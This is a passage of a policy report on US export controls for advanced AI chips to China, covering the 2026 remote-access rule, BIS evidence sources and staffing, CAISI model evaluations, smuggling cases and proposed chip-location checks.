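The table shows how many chips it takes to reach the threshold at Nvidia's published speeds. Each GB300 combines two Blackwell processors with a conventional processor, so the table counts each Blackwell processor separately.

| Chip | TPP | Number at the threshold | Their combined speed on 16-bit numbers (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,400 | 750 |
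| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 750 |
| Blackwell processor in a GB300 | about 60,000 | about 200 | 500 |

The threshold therefore equals about 100 GB300s. Nvidia sells them in racks with 72 Blackwell processors each, so a data center would reach the limit with fewer than three full racks.

The newest chips reach the threshold sooner than their usefulness for training would suggest, because the threshold uses each chip's highest TPP in any number format. The Blackwell processor in a GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000. Developers do much of their training in 8-bit or 16-bit formats, in which its TPP would be only about 40,000.

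A developer could still train a useful model below the threshold. On 760 H100s, the main training run for DeepSeek's V3 would take about 146 days. On 200 of the Blackwell processors, it would take about 220 days if they reached the same fraction of their rated speed as the H100s. But V3 dates from 2024, and the threshold is less than 1% of the 100,000 chips that Heim and Huang were already considering for a training run in early 2025.

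It is also low for a company that wants to serve many users. A model the size of Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Sixteen H100s would hold one copy with some memory left for users' conversations, so 760 could run about 47 copies. BIS wrote that it wanted to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, and this number suggests the limit could affect both.

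The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries receive more than twice the new threshold of computing power each year without a license. But that allowance was for ordinary buyers, while the new threshold covers only computing power supplied to companies from China and the other listed places.

### Existing data centers and recommender systems

Data centers that were already supplying more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. BIS wrote that those that continued without one would "face future export restrictions".

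This is a weaker threat than an immediate penalty, probably because many of these data centers had received their chips lawfully and rented them out when BIS did not regulate renting. The threat should matter most to an operator that needs new American chips every year or two, and less to one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS also made claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind had been legal. Morrison Foerster called these claims "significant but contestable" and advised companies to assess the risk of enforcement. This disagreement and the one over Kratsios's statement both concern whether a Chinese company's use of chips abroad broke the older rules.

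The control exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS said these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to Chinese internet companies with many foreign users, because recommending videos to hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power.

The exemption also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model. A data center operator relying on the exemption would have to know who its customer was and what the customer was doing with the chips. BIS raised a similar difficulty in October 2023, and three years later it still has to rely mainly on operators' own checks.

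### Five more countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS described these countries as presenting "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and did not give figures for any of them in its summary.

Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a license under this provision, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The American company must still comply with the separate control on serving Chinese customers.

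The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. The threat gives foreign governments a reason to police their own data centers, which BIS has few staff to inspect.

Three of the five countries appeared in the year's two main cases. Kratsios had said that Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, and the Megaspeed investigation concerned servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Neither case explains why BIS included Indonesia and Brazil, so officials must have had other evidence or a broader concern about where Chinese companies were renting chips.

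### Foundries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also tightens the January 2025 requirement that chip factories presume an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is in a place now subject to a license requirement. Designers that BIS has approved or authorized keep their easier treatment.

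The government will now see more orders from designers in countries such as Singapore before a foundry ships the chips. There was already some reason for concern about that route, since two of the companies BIS listed in January 2025 over the Sophgo case were in Singapore. The foundry changes have no obvious connection to Kimi K3, because Moonshot's alleged violations involved finished Nvidia products.

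BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce the rule. This removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the control on the weights of closed models. It also restored the earlier license requirements for many countries.

The administration had criticized the Diffusion Rule for burdening friendly countries, but it has now imposed a narrower version of the same idea. The new rule requires licenses for five countries, while the Diffusion Rule set quotas for about 120. The new rule also goes further in restricting Chinese developers from renting chips abroad, which mattered most to them and which the Diffusion Rule never directly stopped.

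### What BIS cited

In its opening explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that access to large amounts of computing power could help foreign actors train and run models for military and intelligence work. Its examples were weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation. The bureau did not name any Chinese model, developer or data center company in this explanation, and it did not offer measurements of how good Chinese models had become.

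It called the new control "a logical extension" of the existing license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies. That reasoning does not depend on K3, because it makes little sense to let a company rent thousands of chips in Thailand if the United States won't let it buy one there.

The idea was also much older than K3. BIS had asked for public comments on cloud access in October 2023, and officials already knew before K3 that Chinese companies rented chips abroad. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before the release that finishing the rule could help the department push back on criticism.

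K3 could still have affected the timing or the details. The main control restricts what Kratsios said Moonshot had done in Thailand, an accusation he made less than four months before the rule came out. Megaspeed is at least as plausible a trigger. BIS released the rule within days of Huang's resignation and Bessent's complaint, when the Commerce Department badly needed to show that it was acting. The five-country license requirement fits the Megaspeed case better than the control on renting does, because the suspicion was that chips had physically gone to China.

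John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the rule without mentioning either case. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". That is true, and it makes the rule's timing harder to attribute to any one Chinese model.

The rule came out the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. In 2025 the administration had suspended its affiliates rule as part of a truce with China, but this time it tightened a control just before a meeting. This suggests that domestic pressure outweighed the risk to the talks, or that officials expected Beijing to tolerate the rule.

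### A rule BIS did not write

BIS said that Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work on the rule and written its text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The statement supports the view that pressure from outside Commerce decided the timing, because Bessent ran the department that wrote the rule and had just accused Commerce of being slow. The statement is harder to reconcile with The Information's report that Commerce was finalizing its own rule. Perhaps Treasury and the National Security Council took over a draft that BIS had been working on for some time, or Commerce only handled the last steps of publication.

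The remote access rule may have had less technical review than usual. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees extensively in 2023, and industry lawyers are now asking questions that such committees can answer, such as when two data centers count as linked.

### Early effects and objections

The first measurable effects were on companies that rent out chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Some of the delayed business may go ahead if BIS grants licenses, so the lasting loss could be much smaller.

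SemiAnalysis also estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Nvidia sold far fewer licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October, roughly 80,000. The difference would be less significant if the estimate includes chips that Nvidia sold legally before BIS restricted them. If most of the chips were smuggled, a rule about renting chips addresses only part of the problem.

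SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may do more training in China and run their finished models overseas. This would fit the technical needs of both, since a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, while a company can serve its users from many smaller groups of chips.

The main objection to the rule is that it will help Chinese chipmakers. The broker CITIC CLSA expected it to speed up Chinese developers' move to domestic chips for training and running models, according to *中信里昂：远程访问新规或催化中国AI实验室加速转向国产芯片* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 中金在线. The broker thought that, in the short term, new models might take longer to appear and developers' profit margins would fall.

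These predictions are compatible with what the rule's supporters want, at least for a while, because slower releases would mean the controls were working. The rule would work against their aims later if the extra customers helped Huawei and others improve their chips faster. For now, production limits Huawei's sales more than demand does, so the rule is likely to hurt Chinese developers before it helps Chinese chipmakers much.

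CITIC CLSA considered Zhipu (Z.ai) relatively well placed. One plausible reason is that BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, so the company has had longer than its competitors to prepare to work without American technology. Moonshot looks more exposed if Kratsios was right about Thailand, because the rule covers both chip shipments to Thailand and large-scale chip rental there. Large rentals already running on November 19 can continue without a license until February 17, so the models Moonshot releases before then will be weak evidence of the rule's effect.

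## How evidence reaches the officials who write the rules

BIS learns about Chinese AI and the chips behind it from sources ranging from developers' papers to smuggling prosecutions. The evidence can arrive the day a model comes out or years after the event. Very little of it shows both what a Chinese organization achieved and which American products it used. The speeds below are rough estimates based on the episodes since 2015.

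| Source | What it can establish | Typical speed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' papers | A model's design and claimed training | Same day as the model | The developer chooses what to disclose |
| Company filings | Sales, losses, notices from the government | Days to months | Billing addresses can hide where goods went |
| Chip teardowns | Who made a part | Months | One sample reveals little about quantities |
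| Government model tests | How well a released model performs | A week to eight months | Results depend on the choice of tests |
| AI companies' reports | Suspicious use of their own models | Days to months | They compete with the companies they accuse |
| Journalists and think tanks | Supply chains, leaked plans | Days to a year | Anonymous sources, repeated guesses |
| Intelligence agencies | Possibly secret buyers and military users | Unknown | Outsiders can't check it |
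| Congress | Records it gets from companies and agencies | Days to months | Members select material to support a case |
| Criminal cases | How particular goods moved | Often years | They cover only people who got caught |
| End-use checks and license data | Where declared goods went | Weeks to years | Smugglers don't declare their goods |
| Advisory committees | Whether a limit makes technical sense | Weeks | Members often work for affected companies |

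### Papers, filings and teardowns

A developer's technical paper is often the most detailed account of a model available to outsiders. DeepSeek had no reason to hide its H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally, but a company that trained on smuggled chips would probably not mention them. Officials can therefore learn more from papers about gaps in old rules than about violations of current ones.

Companies take more care over filings to investors because they can face penalties for misleading statements. Nvidia, for example, made the terms of the H20 restriction public in its April 2025 filing. Some Chinese developers now publish accounts too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce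 Department. Accounts that include computing costs still wouldn't show which chips a developer used.

A teardown laboratory opens a chip's package and compares the silicon with known designs. The comparison is strong evidence of who manufactured the chip, because a company can't easily fake the layout of billions of transistors, but it doesn't identify the buyer. TechInsights could show that TSMC had made the die in Huawei's processor, but connecting the die to Sophgo took other evidence, such as the orders TSMC received. Laboratories also have to obtain the product first, which can take months.

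### What CAISI has found

CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI has published at least five evaluations since then, one with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Models tested | Results published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every test |
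| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.2, from Zhipu | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Far behind the best US models at hacking, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

To combine many tests into one score, CAISI adapts a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task:

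Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on an ability scale where 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

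By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can't train on problems they haven't seen, so the private test is probably better evidence of general ability. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results.

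CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also differed from the developer's claims. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

The evaluation of Kimi K3 was faster and narrower. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

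K3 could therefore break into a small, poorly defended network if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3 would be less dangerous in practice than the test suggests. The testers also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure the models' full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap between those models and K3.

CAISI published its test results the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot. The tests can't confirm or refute his claims about chips or copying, because CAISI can't tell from a model's behavior which chips trained it or where the training data came from.

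These evaluations are of limited use for writing chip rules because nobody can test the model DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. An eight-month lag might mean that the controls hold China back a great deal or hardly at all. BIS didn't include any measurements of Chinese models in its opening explanation of the November 2026 rule, although CAISI had published all five evaluations by then.

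Delay in publishing evaluations is less of a problem than it used to be. CAISI published its first results on DeepSeek eight months after R1 came out, though it was not instructed to do this work until July 2025. It published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons at length, 36 days after the model's release. That was four days after Trump announced the H200 sales, but other officials in the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, may have known the results before they were published.

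The department's leaders also interpret the findings for the public. In CAISI's September 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This was a fair summary of the hardest tests, but the gap was small on several others. CAISI doesn't seem to suppress unwelcome results. It found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones in that first evaluation, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven tests.

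### Copying, leaks and secret intelligence

American AI companies hold the usage records that could reveal distillation. They may be able to link suspicious accounts to a developer through payments or network addresses, but they can't see what the developer did with the models' answers.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese models. They concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Some of their evidence may be in a classified annex, which makes the claim hard to judge. The report came out four days after the remote access rule, so the published version can't have prompted the rule. If the finding is right, it supports remedies other than chip controls, such as the report's recommendations to share information about threats and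 penalize companies that extract capabilities illicitly.

Journalists can reach people who would never write to BIS, and think tanks can work through calculations that officials haven't had time to do. Their sources may have their own motives, as the former officials who described the delayed Phytium listing probably did. People can also mistake repetition for confirmation. SemiAnalysis's estimate of DeepSeek's chips was no more reliable after the House select committee used it, although it had become more official.

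Intelligence agencies may be able to identify military users and hidden buyers that public sources can't. But secrecy causes problems even inside the government. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS keeps information about license applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and doesn't give the other agencies that review the applications ready access to all of it.

Members of advisory committees know the technology well but often work for companies that a rule would affect. The committees are most useful for questions whose answers can be checked, such as how to count a chip's operations. BIS needs more independence from them when it decides how much computing power China should have.

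### Congress and the courts

Congressional committees find little evidence on their own, but they can get documents that companies and agencies would rather keep private. Moolenaar obtained Nvidia's records of its work with DeepSeek, and Mast released the records of H200 approvals.

Federal law generally keeps license applications confidential. This keeps a company's competitors from learning who its customers are and what they buy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether BIS follows its own policy. Until Mast released the records, researchers couldn't compare the number of chips BIS had approved with the small number that reached China.

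A 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on licensing for listed companies and on end-use checks, according to Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Weigh Impact of New BIS Licensing Transparency Law* (2025) thought the reports could lead BIS to examine these companies' license applications more closely and take longer to answer exporters.

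The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 that it had granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List from April through December 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under Biden. The monthly rate fell from about 44 to fewer than two. The comparison leaves out Chinese buyers that aren't on the Entity List, so it is weak evidence about AI chip sales as a whole.

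Criminal cases provide the most detailed evidence of smuggling. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in Southeast Asia. One was a co-founder of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how the men allegedly fooled inspectors by setting up dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers in place of the real ones, which had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm.

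The public usually learns of a smuggling scheme long after it began, but BIS agents helped lead this investigation, so the officials who write the rules could have known about it before the public did. Even proof of one large scheme wouldn't show how common smuggling is.

### Checking where the chips are

BIS can also check on buyers in person. In a post-shipment check, an officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. BIS staff then rate the result as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before the goods were shipped.

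BIS selected 174 shipments for these checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That was about one in every 10,000 exports. Most exports are ordinary goods and BIS picks shipments that seem risky, so the ratio makes the coverage look worse than it was. But the auditors found that BIS had left 99 of its 642 checks from 2020 to 2024 open in its computer system, and had never carried out 23 of those. Its managers didn't know this until the audit.

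The 23 shipments were worth $1.75 million in total. That would buy about six servers with eight advanced chips each, assuming $300,000 per server, so the missed checks probably didn't hide a large diversion of AI chips. The failures to follow up are more worrying. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, BIS hadn't put the Chinese companies on its internal watch list, which would have brought closer scrutiny of their later purchases. In a companion audit on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) had already criticized BIS's oversight of these checks. BIS accepted the China audit's recommendations.

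American officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy of restricting foreign companies if their government prevented a check for too long. Selected checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year. The policy probably helped, though China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions during that period. Lokmat Times reported that David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, told Congress he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods.

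Checks in China are also a poor way to find most smuggled chips. If a smuggler declares a shipment for Malaysia and then sends it on to Shenzhen, BIS has no record of a Chinese buyer to visit. An inspector in Malaysia would have to notice that the chips were missing. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that a single officer once covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

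### Staff and money

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A few months earlier, an advocacy group cited reports that only two inspectors covered all of China (Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025)). Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July 2026 that BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad and asked for 65. The totals of 12 and 25 may not count exactly the same jobs, but the number has grown.

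The enforcement unit had 299 positions in 2026, and Kessler wanted 669. BIS's total budget that year was $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 total positions for 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

The latest detailed staffing figures are from fiscal year 2024, when GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS, up from 403 in 2013. More than half of the increase went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. The part of BIS that reviews license applications and writes export rules had 218 positions in 2024, one more than in 2013. In those years BIS took on the chip controls and much broader restrictions on Russia.

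Kessler pointed to a rise in penalties, from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, as proof of stronger enforcement. A settlement with the design software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties that BIS imposed in 2025. Because a single case can change such totals so much, they are a poor measure of how much smuggling BIS detects.

Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). He may be right, but an agency that relies on fines has a reason to pursue large American companies, which can pay, ahead of foreign shell companies, which can disappear.

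### From a finding to a rule

Suppose a BIS analyst learns that a company in Singapore is sending AI chips to China. The lead may go no further because, according to Kessler, enforcement staff have "more cases and leads than they can handle". If someone follows it up, the quickest response is an is-informed letter to the company's suppliers. BIS can also send the lead to its investigators, who may want to keep it quiet while they build a case, because a public rule or listing could warn the suspects.

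The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs support from other departments to put a company on the Entity List. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy vote on each proposal, and Treasury joins them where appropriate. According to BIS, any member agency can propose a change. Its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one.

With four departments voting, listing a company takes three votes, so any two departments can block it. Any one department can keep a company on the list once it is there. It therefore takes stronger evidence to get a company listed than to keep it listed. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials. Listings can also stall for other reasons, as Phytium's did in 2020 and CXMT's may have in 2024.

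Changing a technical limit usually means writing a rule, which takes longer. BIS staff work out the limit, and officials at the other departments comment on the draft. The National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president, can start this process, as it did for the 2022 rule. It can also hold a draft back while the president negotiates with China. The White House's regulatory review office can return a significant rule for changes before BIS sends it to the Federal Register.

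These steps often take longer than gathering the evidence. Officials understood the problem with the A800 by December 2022 but did not publish the fix until October 2023. They responded faster to the TSMC die, sending a letter within weeks and publishing a rule within about three months. Departments also have different goals, and by November 2026 Treasury wanted faster action than Commerce.

Evidence can also lose its effect later, when companies apply for licenses. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. If Defense had agreed to a sale only because of such a condition, BIS would have removed the protection Defense was relying on.

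### Sources with money at stake

The companies that know most about these chips and models often have a financial stake in the rules. Nvidia knows its customers better than BIS does, but it earns more if it can sell to China. Anthropic and other American developers know how to judge a rival's model, but they benefit commercially from controls that slow Chinese companies. Chinese developers have reasons to boast about their models and to stay quiet about how they got their chips.

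BIS needs the knowledge of companies that have a stake in its rules, and that stake doesn't make their statements false. A good check is whether a statement helps or hurts the person making it. Jensen Huang's December testimony about smuggling is more credible because it weakens his company's case for looser rules. Nvidia's earlier statements playing down smuggling deserved less weight because they supported that case.

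When BIS asks for money, it also has an interest in describing its recent enforcement as a success and its remaining problems as large, and Kessler did both in the same testimony.

### Proposals for better detection

The most prominent proposal is to check where chips are by timing their responses. A trusted server sends a chip a request, the chip signs its response with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within about 400 kilometers of the server, since the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds.

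A location check can time how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip can't easily pass for a nearby one unless someone copies its key. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS or companies could introduce these checks within about a year using features that chips already have. The checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They also wouldn't detect the kind of renting the White House alleged in Thailand, because those chips could be where their owner said they were.

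Avellar and Grunewald also propose making owners return randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a company has secretly sold 10% of its chips and BIS asks for 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Dummy servers wouldn't help, because BIS could test whatever came back. The requests would interrupt honest companies' work, so BIS would probably save them for risky buyers. Avellar and Grunewald would also let independent auditors do more of the inspecting, but BIS has no system for accrediting them.

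It is harder to detect what a rented chip is being used for. Ansari cites research in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are trying to disguise their work. Developing a tamper-resistant meter for the chips could take up to four years, and getting enough chips with meters into use could take another four.

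Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills in April, including some on advanced chips. ABC News reported that Senate proposals to have the Commerce Department track AI chips and to let Congress review export licenses for China were still pending.

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a different approach in April 2025, when they introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act to reward people who report export violations. Rewards could expose schemes that inspections miss, because an employee may know that the servers in a data center are fakes. BIS fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026, and a reward of a tenth of that fine would be about $25 million. But large rewards would also attract false or trivial reports, and BIS already has more leads than it can follow.

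## Whether Chinese advances cause rule changes

The time between a piece of evidence about China and a change in US chip controls has ranged from one day to just over three years. In the table, this time runs from the day the evidence became public to the day the government announced or made the change. A "workaround" means any legal or illegal way of getting chips or computing power that the rules at the time failed to stop.

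| Type | Evidence and date | Change and date | Days between | Did the official reasons mention this kind of evidence? | Had work on the change already begun? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GLM-130B, August 2022 | First chip rule, October 7, 2022 | about 60 | No | Yes |
| Model | DeepSeek V3, December 26, 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 13, 2025 | 18 | No | Almost certainly |
| Model | DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | H20 restricted, April 9, 2025 | 79 | No | Unclear |
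| Model | Kimi K2, July 11, 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, July 14, 2025 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Model | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 6, 2025 | H200 sales allowed, December 8, 2025 | 32 | No | Unclear |
| Model | Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | Remote access rule, November 16, 2026 | 123 | No | Partly |
| Chip or computer | Tianhe-2 ranked first, June 2013 | Four organizations listed, February 18, 2015 | about 610 | Yes | No |
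| Chip or computer | Article on Phytium's chips, April 7, 2021 | Phytium listed, April 8, 2021 | 1 | In general terms | Yes |
| Chip or computer | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, August 29, 2023 | Revised chip rule, October 17, 2023 | 49 | No | Yes |
| Workaround | Nvidia's A800, November 2022 | Revised chip rule, October 17, 2023 | about 340 | Yes | No |
| Workaround | Chips just under the limits, Raimondo's warning of December 2, 2023 | H20 restricted, April 9, 2025 | 494 | No | No |
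| Workaround | TSMC die in a Huawei processor, October 2024 | Foundry rule, January 15, 2025 | about 85 | Yes | Partly |
| Workaround | Chinese use of overseas data centers, BIS notice of October 17, 2023 | Remote access rule, November 16, 2026 | 1,126 | Yes | No |

Three of the changes appear twice because each followed both a workaround and a more famous event. BIS revised the chip rule 49 days after Huawei's phone came out, but about 340 days after Nvidia confirmed the A800. The government restricted the H20 chip 79 days after R1, but 494 days after Raimondo had threatened to control chips like it. The remote access rule came 123 days after Kimi K3, but BIS had described the problem more than three years earlier. The government looks quick when the count starts from the famous event, but in all three cases the new control restricted the workaround, which was much older.

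### Workarounds fit the rules most closely

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the controls from 2022 to 2024 as a cycle of action and reaction, and matches many of the changes to specific gaps. In one example, two SMIC plants, one for advanced chips and one for older types, were joined by an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them. They worked in effect as a single factory, but suppliers could treat the older plant as a separate customer. In December 2024 BIS added a warning sign for plants physically connected to a site that makes advanced chips. BIS very likely knew of such a building when it wrote that provision.

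The rules match workarounds more closely than they match models partly because BIS can regulate chips, tools and the companies that receive them, but not a model that a Chinese company trains in China. A strong model may be evidence that the controls have a gap, but officials still have to find out where it is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mentioned Chinese AI progress in general terms. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) quoted a US intelligence assessment that China was "rapidly expanding and improving" its AI. That statement would fit almost any chip rule of the past five years, and it doesn't explain why BIS removed the limit on link speed or chose a particular density.

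The evidence that Kimi K3 influenced a rule is stronger than for most models. On August 7, 2026, 22 days after K3's release, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, and connected the review to K3. By late August a small group in the administration was working on a rule, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. Companies might see a draft as early as September, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*.

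Jensen Huang's resignation in November therefore came too late to explain why officials started this work, though it may explain why they finished when they did. The Megaspeed investigation had been under way since 2024, so it could have influenced both the start and the finish. K3's release, and the White House's accusation against Moonshot six days later, most likely led officials to give an old problem higher priority.

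Chinese chips have given US officials reasons both to tighten export rules and to loosen them. Huawei's Ascend processors gave them a reason to restrict memory and foundry services in 2024 and 2025, and then a reason to allow H200 sales to China. It is hard to predict how BIS will respond to a new Chinese chip without knowing whether officials see it as a sign of China's strength or of its dependence on foreign suppliers.

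### Why famous cases overstate the link

People remember R1 and the H20 together because the US restricted the chip after the model was released. Models that weren't followed by a restriction are less memorable, so a list of well-known cases leaves most of them out.

A fairer test starts with the models. Take nine notable Chinese ones since 2021 and look at the first change to the chip controls in the four months or so after each:

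- **No change:** PanGu-α and Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021, and DeepSeek V4 in 2026.
- **Looser controls:** Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking.
- **Tighter controls:** GLM-130B, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3.

BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, the same month that CAISI published its evaluation of V4, but the guidance had no evident connection to V4. BIS was answering exporters' questions about an existing requirement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

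Four of the nine models preceded tighter controls, but officials had done most of the work on those controls before two of them, GLM-130B and V3, appeared. That leaves only R1 and K3 as models that could have prompted the changes. The sample is small, and someone else might choose different models, but a list that begins with the models gives a very different impression from one that begins with the rules.

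Timing alone can't show that even those two mattered. From December 2024 to July 2026, Chinese developers released at least eight notable models, or about five a year. If they had come out at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any 90-day period would have been:

1 − e^(−5 × 90 ÷ 365) ≈ 71%

Most rules would then have followed a notable Chinese model within three months even if officials had ignored every one of them.

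Because rules take time to draft, short gaps are even less informative. Among full rules with a strong link to their evidence, the foundry rule was the fastest, at about 85 days, and BIS was already reconsidering the controls when the die was found. In the cases with the three shortest gaps in the table (1, 3 and 18 days), the decision almost certainly came first.

Orders to a single company are an exception because the government can send them within weeks, as it did after the TSMC teardown. R1 could therefore have influenced the H20 decision, which came 79 days later.

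The choice of end date can also make the gap between an advance and a rule change misleading. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that the first restrictions of 2022 became public on September 1, when BIS had only sent letters. Measuring to that date shortens the gap after GLM-130B to less than a month, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to have influenced the restrictions.

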